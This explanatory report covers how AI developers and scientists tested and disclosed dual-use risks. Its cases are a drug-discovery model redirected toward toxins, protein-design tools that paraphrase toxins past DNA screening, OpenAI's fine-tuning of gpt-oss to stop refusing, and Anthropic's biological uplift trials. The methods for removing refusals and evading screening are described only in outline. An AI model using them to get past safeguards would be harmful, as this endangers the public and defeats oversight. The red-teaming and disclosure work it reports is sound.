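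Delaying a release can also give potential victims time to prepare, and OpenAI used its preview to ask banks to stop using voice checks. In April 2026, the V.O.I.C.E. classification still listed banks' voice checks as a target. Consumer Reports wanted the cloning companies to strengthen their safeguards. Stronger safeguards would do more than another company withholding its tool, because every service that requires only a ticked box also helps attackers get past the stricter ones.

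## Chemistry and biology: two teams that tested their own tools

A company that sells voice cloning can close an account or tighten a check after launch. Scientists who find that their own methods could help an attacker have less room for error, because they can't recall a paper once it is published. In 2022 a small drug-discovery firm had to decide how much to disclose about an exercise in which its software proposed thousands of probable poisons. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft faced a similar decision about a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders.

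### The drug-discovery exercise

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses computers to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference series, invited the firm to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Switzerland started the series in 2014 to monitor how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons.

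The firm's researchers had not considered the question before. They had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but only on computers, and they thought of security as a problem for people who handle dangerous materials. They later admitted that they "were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade" (quoted in Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*).

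The software generates molecules and scores them, normally avoiding those it predicts to be toxic. For the exercise, the firm's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, had it look for toxic ones instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The candidates included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

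The result made Ekins and Urbina uncomfortable, and they wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They did not use the computer to narrow down the list, nor did they make or test any of the molecules. They presented the exercise at the conference, briefed the White House's science office, and described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review published in October 2026, the team withheld operational detail.

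The list included known weapons, which suggests that the search was going in the right direction. It does not show how many of the new molecules would really be toxic, or whether anyone could make them. The 2026 review concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a tool, not how dangerous its products are. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the exercise is evidence of plausibility.

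Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had often failed in practice. She thought new rules could be premature until someone showed that the technology would readily help to make a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that quickly generating so many candidates could still speed up the work. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the alarm unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. An attacker who can make a new poison can probably make an old one, so the new one adds little risk unless it gets past a control designed to catch the old ones.

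The team suggested that developers could check users' credentials before giving them models, data or code that are easy to misuse, or keep a tool on their own servers and limit how many molecules each user can generate. It also suggested ethical training for students, a code of conduct for companies and a hotline for reporting abuse. But the firm had relied on public data and open-source software, so access controls on new tools would not have stopped a competent chemist from repeating the exercise. For the same reason, withholding the details probably delayed a skilled attacker only a little. It was more of an obstacle to people who lacked the skill to repeat the work, though they would also have had the most trouble making anything on the list.

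### The weakness in DNA screening

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Before filling an order, many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to compare the requested sequence with sequences from known toxins and disease-causing organisms. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that both checks follow voluntary guidance from the American government and an industry consortium of more than 40 companies.

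In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a founder of its Aether Committee, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity when he wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the screening software would no longer recognise it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with two manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test the idea on computers. The redesigned sequences passed the existing checks.

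The researchers then expanded the test, creating more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and submitting them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Microsoft's page for *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands got through. After the software makers repaired the systems, they caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous variants in a second trial, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. These two results do not show how much the systems improved, because the first is not a detection rate.

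The variants were also only computer predictions, and many might not have worked as proteins. Diggans pointed out that researchers cannot settle the question by making the proteins and seeing whether they are "excellent weapons". A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as substitutes. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that the design tools tested may not yet be good enough to make a protein that both works and gets past the repaired software.

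Wittmann and colleagues also retested the four repaired systems, this time on short fragments of the redesigned sequences, and published the results in July 2026. Two systems detected the fragments reliably without further changes and exceeded the standard in American screening guidance. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both improved. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They want software that predicts what a sequence does rather than only checking what it resembles, but none is ready for use.

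### Repair before disclosure

The 2025 team borrowed its procedure from computer security. Someone who finds a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw in a program, usually tells the program's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to release a fix. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff, and the team modelled its work on the emergency response groups that handle such flaws.

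The weakness affected several companies' products, whereas a software flaw usually affects only one maker's. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening systems, asked whom the team could safely tell. The researchers decided they could tell anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This is marginal-risk reasoning applied to people, since telling an expert who could find the flaw that quickly adds little danger and may gain the team a helper.

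According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the partners worked confidentially for ten months on testing methods and repairs, and the team delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the repairs. The paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began. Microsoft says companies have adopted the repairs globally, but a repair helps only when a manufacturer screens orders with the updated software, and screening was voluntary.

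The drug-discovery firm could not have followed this procedure, because its exercise exposed a general property of software that many groups already had, not a faulty product that somebody could repair. The firm could warn others in its field, or keep quiet and hope nobody else had the idea.

### An outside body decides who sees the data

After the repair, the 2025 team had to decide how much to publish. A full account would have helped other scientists check and improve the work, but it could also have shown an attacker how to look for the next weakness. Publishing a list of the variants that still got through would have been even riskier.

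The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom urged full transparency and others restraint. Diggans had seen the same disagreement among reviewers of an earlier report on the pilot test. Those reviewers' opinions depended on their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious had the most influence because the team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

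The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent bad actors from reproducing it.

The solution was to give control of the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Researchers who want it apply to IBBIS and state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts judges each request and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. The material is in several tiers, which range from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

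IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, which gives the committee some independence, as Meta's trust does for its Oversight Board. The separation is incomplete, because Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-wrote the study. According to Microsoft, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage dangerous information. The team used IBBIS again for the supplementary data from its later retest.

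IBBIS's committee has to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests how developers could make similar decisions about access to their tools. Its criteria depend on how dangerous the tool is and on whether the user gets a copy of the model or only sends requests to the developer's server.

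| Risk of misuse | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a server |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Verified members of the scientific community with a reason to use it | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4. High | Those who also have a specific project that requires it | Verified members of the scientific community with a reason to use it |

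At the second level, an institutional email address may be enough. At the third, the developer might hold a video call, check an identity document or look for publications. At the fourth, it might ask for proof of funding and speak to a colleague who knows about the project.

Such checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have an honest purpose but few publications and no well-known employer. Several people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person rather than an automatic check to judge the evidence. Human review costs money, and many academic developers lack the staff and money to run checks for years. An outside body that serves many research groups could spread the cost and apply the same standard to everyone.

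### Whether to publish such work at all

One reason to publish is that defenders need the information. At the National Academies workshop, Diggans warned that too much vagueness can slow research on countermeasures. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted science to be open by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Publication can also warn people who, like Ekins and Urbina before them, have never thought about misuse. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called their paper a "wake-up call" for other drug-discovery companies.

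The strongest argument against publishing is that publication is permanent, while the danger of a finding can grow. One workshop participant gave the example of a paper that shows how to get from A to B, followed years later by another that shows how to get from B to C. Each might look harmless to its reviewers, but together they show how to get from A to C. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, questioned whether openness should remain the default now that dangerous work is cheaper and many more people can do it.

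Tiered access is a compromise, and it has critics. Jim Brase of the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that it would work well in practice, because a developer loses control of a tool as soon as an outsider has a copy. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press was more hopeful, and suggested something like staged release for research findings.

Neither side has much evidence about how real attackers would use such papers. The two teams tested software rather than people, and they did not measure how much their findings would help an attacker. Anthropic tried to measure that kind of help in its 2025 trials of chatbots with novices. Reviewers therefore rely on judgement, which their instructions can affect. When the start-up EvolutionaryScale had outside experts review its protein models, it asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and the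 experts reached agreement fairly easily. This narrower focus may be a better way to reach a decision, but it could also lead reviewers to overlook a danger that depends on a further discovery.

An older dispute shows that a recommendation to withhold information may not be followed. In 2011 two research groups submitted papers on modified bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving out details that someone could misuse, but a World Health Organization panel then supported full publication. Imperiale, who was on the American board, says that the journals, the researchers and the National Institutes of Health did not follow its first recommendation.

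Imperiale concluded that the publication stage is far too late to stop dangerous work. By then the results exist, the researchers want credit for them, and a team that one journal refuses can try another. He, Sever and others at the workshop wanted scientists and funders to consider misuse before research begins. According to National Academies, he also doubted that scientists were well prepared to do so. He said that he, like most other biologists, had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, before he joined the advisory board.

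## OpenAI's open-weight model and the test of deliberate misuse, 2025

A company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, and anyone who downloads them can train them further. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

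### Why open weights are the hardest case

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists three ways to argue that a model with a dangerous capability is protected against malicious users: they cannot get harmful help from it, monitoring would catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. None of these arguments holds once the weights are public, because anyone can download the model, train it to stop refusing, and run it on a computer that nobody monitors. OpenAI therefore has to show that the model could not do severe harm even after an attacker had modified it.

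In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize developers of recent open models for estimating possible harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. This method tests the model as released, with a safeguard that a determined attacker would remove first.

OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model twice. It had planned to publish in June, but chief executive Sam Altman delayed the release for what he called "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). In July, with the launch due the following week, OpenAI delayed it again. Altman wrote that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed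 Again* quotes him as adding, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." "This one can't be deprecated," said Aidan Clark, one of the company's research leaders, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

OpenAI released both models on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The safety delay lasted about three weeks, whereas the full GPT-2 was delayed nine months. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but fits on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

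### Playing a well-funded attacker

Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, call their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That last assumption probably depends more on expertise than on money, because OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

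The researchers used reinforcement learning in two stages. In this method, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. In the first stage, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI's safety training would therefore have done little to stop this attacker.

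In the second stage, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it specialist material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it trailed human experts most. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions.

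OpenAI's researchers did not try to make the model better at AI research, because they judged it far from dangerous in that field and thought a little extra training would not change this. They kept the retrained versions private and described their methods only in outline, so that the paper would not serve as a manual.

### What the retrained model could do

The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its High danger level, so a weaker model should be below it too. To estimate marginal risk, they also compared the retrained model with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results of the four main biology tests.

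| What the test covers | Expert score for comparison | Retrained gpt-oss and the experts | Retrained gpt-oss and o3 | Retrained gpt-oss and open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
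| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

How the models compare with experts depends on which expert score is used. The 80 per cent in the second row is the combined score of the experts' most common answers. Every model tested beat 63 per cent, the score that separates the top fifth of individual experts from the rest. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports tests of the final version rather than the near-final one used in the paper, also puts o3 first on that test.

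SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The comparison with other open models probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because the researchers had not retrained those models in the same way.

In cybersecurity, the retraining achieved little. On professional-level puzzles the model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a network without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. Most failures came from general weaknesses,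 such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the model's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data. This might have been a more durable safeguard than refusals, which an attacker can switch off. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without halving that data.

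The elicitation problem that Goldstein and Sastry describe remains after this training, so "worst-case" is a strong term. The researchers acknowledge that their training data were small and patchy, that they used simple tools, and that they did not try restoring the filtered material. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because techniques improve. Attackers can apply these later techniques to weights that are already public.

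### The framework and the decision

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability, each with two danger levels: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. In biology this means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, and in cybersecurity it can mean automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Critical models need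 safeguards even during development, and the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate ones. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Staff summarise a model's test results in one report and its planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends what to do. The group has expertise and access to the evidence, but the company leadership it advises appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision.

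For gpt-oss, the group reviewed the malicious fine-tuning and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The open release depended on this finding, because a High model would have needed safeguards that nobody could maintain on other people's computers. The month before, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent despite treating it as High in biology, but that product ran on OpenAI's own servers, where the company could maintain safeguards.

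OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It concluded that it would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they appeared partway through the review. SecureBio had found the retrained gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek R1, but in OpenAI's follow-up tests the two newer models were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. The estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss fell during the review because other companies had released their models.

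OpenAI weighed the risk of misuse against the benefits of a model that people can run privately and adapt. It gave the example of health care in places where cost and confidentiality matter. On a test of realistic medical conversations, gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the test. It wanted them to critique its method, not repeat the experiment, which OpenAI says would have taken too many resources. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

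METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions, but it removed a reference to an early draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. The review also did not cover an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that heavily retrained the model for legitimate reasons and then released the result publicly.

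METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for calling a model High. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on mistakes in published procedures. That test therefore seemed especially important in keeping a model below High. One outside recommendation was to drop it because it is an imperfect representation of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests missed, and added the test on unpublished procedures, where o3 also fell short of the experts.

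OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below certain experts, but not how far it was below the High capability level or whether OpenAI would apply the same threshold to its next model.

### If a rival releases first

The April 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. For any such reduction, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to rigorously confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the reduction publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

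The critics whom Fortune (2025) interviewed saw the clause as giving in to competition. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The writer Gary Marcus took the clause to mean that none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone". Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the openness but worried that companies were changing their safety limits as their models approached them.

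OpenAI had addressed the objection in the framework, where it said it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." It defended the clause by arguing that a reckless release elsewhere raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. If a terrorist can download an equivalent model, a strict filter on OpenAI's version mainly inconveniences honest users.

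The conditions make the clause narrower than its critics suggested, but they do not fully resolve the critics' objections. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen "meaningfully". Being more protective than the least careful developer is also a low standard, and it drops whenever a more careless developer appears. If every company adopted the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards as the others did, provided it stayed slightly more protective than the worst.

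OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, since the model did not reach the High capability level. The clause would also be hard to apply to open weights, because attackers can remove most of the protections that would make one published model safer than another. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has no such clause, but it left the Preparedness Framework in use.

### Whether each release justifies the next

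Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a problem with comparing a model to other open models. They warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical in small steps, so developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

In a made-up example, a score of 100 on some test marks the High level, and the best open model scores 60. A developer publishes a model that scores 64, correctly reporting that it adds little to what anyone can already download. The next developer compares its model with that one and publishes one that scores 68. The tenth release reaches 100, though no developer has added more than 4 points.

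Some of the results for gpt-oss have margins of error several points wide, so a real gain of 4 points could look like no gain. The comparison between the last two versions of GPT-2 had the same problem.

A fixed ceiling stops the sequence in the example, because the tenth developer would have to hold back its model even if it added no more risk than the first one did. OpenAI used both kinds of test for gpt-oss. Its ceiling in biology limits how much a model can help beyond the tools of 2021, so the ceiling does not rise with each new release. This suggests that OpenAI did not base its decision to release gpt-oss on marginal risk alone.

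The ceiling has weaknesses. OpenAI keeps the exact thresholds secret, so outsiders could not easily tell if it raised them. Once a model is above High, the Safety Advisory Group may consider rivals' releases when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the rival-release clause lets the company relax them. The ceiling also binds only OpenAI, so another developer can cite gpt-oss as the existing standard, publish something slightly stronger, and stop at a different level or not at all.

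The argument from marginal risk is usually sound for a single release, provided that the rival model is really as good and as easy to get. It fails as a policy for a whole industry, because each company uses the others' releases as its baseline and then adds to that baseline with its own. One company's restraint cannot solve this, but a limit shared by all the main developers, or set by law, could.

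Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They called for ways to prevent people from retraining a model for particular tasks, and for stronger societal defences against biological and cyber attacks. By December 2025, four months after the release, Coulton had reported that OpenAI was planning as if its new models could pose a High risk. Under the April 2025 rules, OpenAI could publish the weights of such a model only if its safeguards survived retraining or if the company invoked the clause.

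## Anthropic's biological risk trials and the delayed Claude release, 2025

OpenAI judged gpt-oss mainly by comparing its answers with those of experts, which tests what a model knows but not how much it would help a novice. Anthropic tried to measure that help directly by asking two groups of people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, and the other had only the internet. In February 2025, the results led Anthropic to delay one model's release by ten days. In May, it released the next model with additional safeguards, though it had not shown that they were necessary.

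### The frontier red team and the ten-day hold

Anthropic's frontier red team tries to work out the worst that people could do with the most advanced abilities of Claude models, from cyberattacks to biological weapons. The company was recruiting for the team by July 2023, when Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described a first project in biology. Over six months, biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours with the company questioning a private version of a model that lacked the public product's monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though in most areas it did so rarely. Anthropic thought the risk was still small but might become real within two to three years. It wanted to measure how much each new generation of models speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine.

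According to TIME (2026), five members of the Anthropic team led by Logan Graham were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, in February 2025 when they learned the results of a controlled trial. The trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the results in a hotel room for hours but could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held the release for ten days, until they were certain it was safe.

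Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February senior safety staff messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help create biological weapons. The planned release was days away, and competitors were rushing to release their own products.

Under the company's rules at the time, staff wrote a report on a model's test results. Amodei, as chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, as Responsible Scaling Officer, then decided whether the model had reached a dangerous level and whether to release it. Kaplan was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Neither man was independent of the business, but the red team could reach both quickly.

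The ten-day delay was much shorter than the nine months OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, though TIME describes it as an eternity for a company in such a race. Anthropic released its model later that month with its ordinary safeguards.

### How the trial worked

The frontier red team says it runs trials with people because a quiz does not show whether knowledge is useful in practice, and because a model's help matters only in comparison with the easiest alternative, which Anthropic takes to be the internet.

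Anthropic describes two such trials in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its published report on the model's abilities and tests. One trial used Anthropic employees and the other used people recruited through a contractor, Sepal AI. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the other group could also use a version of Claude that did not refuse requests. Everyone could use any software, but nobody received coaching.

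Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. They also looked for critical failures, mistakes that would make a plan fail in reality even if it scored a high percentage.

For the next two models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through Sepal AI and a second firm, Mercor. The table gives the average scores from both rounds, with Anthropic's stated uncertainty.

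| Model and participants | Internet only | Internet and Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal AI recruits | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 | About 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 | About 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, outside recruits | 25% ± 13 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, outside recruits | 25% ± 13 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had also registered in advance that an average score of 80 per cent among people using the model would indicate a dangerous capability. The model stayed below both limits. One employee who used it scored 91 per cent, which may help explain the alarm in the hotel room. However, no participant produced a convincing plan without a critical failure. Anthropic concluded that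 the model was still far enough from the danger level, but warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would not be.

### Why the ratio is hard to read

With so few participants, one person can change the result. If a single member of a nine-person control group had scored 45 points lower, the group's average would have fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the ratio for Opus 4 would have risen from about 2.5 to 3.15, above the acceptable limit.

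The range of plausible ratios depends on what "± 13" means. If it is the standard deviation, the typical spread among individuals, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio with nine people in each group runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is already a 95 per cent interval for each average, the range for the ratio is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the limit. On the first reading, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group for the whole interval to fall below 2.8.

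The results also depend on the marking scheme, which Deloitte updated between the two rounds. According to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic then put the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53 instead of about 2.1. That difference is larger than the gap between Opus 4 and the acceptable limit. Because the scheme changed, the upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable. Under the new scheme, the ratio rose from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.53 for Opus 4.

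If the control group averages 25 per cent, no model could have reached the upper limit of 5 on this scoring, because even perfect plans from everyone else would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had a second upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which a model could reach if that means an average score of 80 per cent, as in the earlier round.

The chance of a successful attack can rise much more than trial scores do. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, all of which must be right, and a score is the chance of getting each one right. Someone scoring 25 per cent would succeed about once in a million attempts, and someone scoring 63 per cent about once in a hundred. The second score is two and a half times the first, but the chance of success is about 10,000 times higher, though still low. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, so these figures don't estimate the actual danger. They show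 why Anthropic needed a separate probability model to translate trial scores into risk, and why it said it was unsure of the translation.

### Safety levels and the burden of proof

Anthropic assessed these results under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary safety framework first published in 2023 and revised for the third time on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. The policy described dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Earlier Claude models had been released under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023, a fixed baseline like the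 2021 one that OpenAI used. For these weapons, ASL-4 concerned models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

The policy allowed the company to release a model under ASL-2 if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, the company first had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model did not need more. If the ASL-3 safeguards were needed but not ready, the company had to reduce the risk by other means until they were.

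Most of Anthropic's tests were therefore meant to rule out a danger. A model that fails a hard enough test is probably below the threshold. Showing that a model has definitely crossed the threshold is harder and usually requires a trial with people. There is a wide range of uncertainty between these two findings, and a model that falls within it cannot be released by the first route.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the limit Anthropic had called acceptable, and every participant's plan had critical failures, but the company judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Other tests also suggested that ASL-3 might be needed. On one long virology task the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic took as a sign of ASL-3 ability, and on another it scored 0.72, in the range that called for more testing. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and reported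 substantially higher risk in some steps toward a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Sonnet 4 did clearly worse, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2 the same day as Opus 4.

### Releasing first and settling the question later

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards. It was still evaluating the model and might go back to ASL-2. Anthropic did not wait for a determination partly because a model's status takes longer to establish the closer the model comes to a threshold. It also wanted the protections working before a model certainly needed them, and expected to learn from running them. It had decided on this approach after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

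Kaplan told Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that when the company could not rule out the risk it wanted to "bias towards caution". The argument for caution is that missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic, while unnecessary safeguards, which the company can remove, use computing power and block some honest questions.

The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and stop an answer if it contains a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and clearly harmless uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At launch they covered only biological weapons. They were meant to stop long, repeated help with a difficult process, and Anthropic did not promise they would catch every request for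 a single well-known fact.

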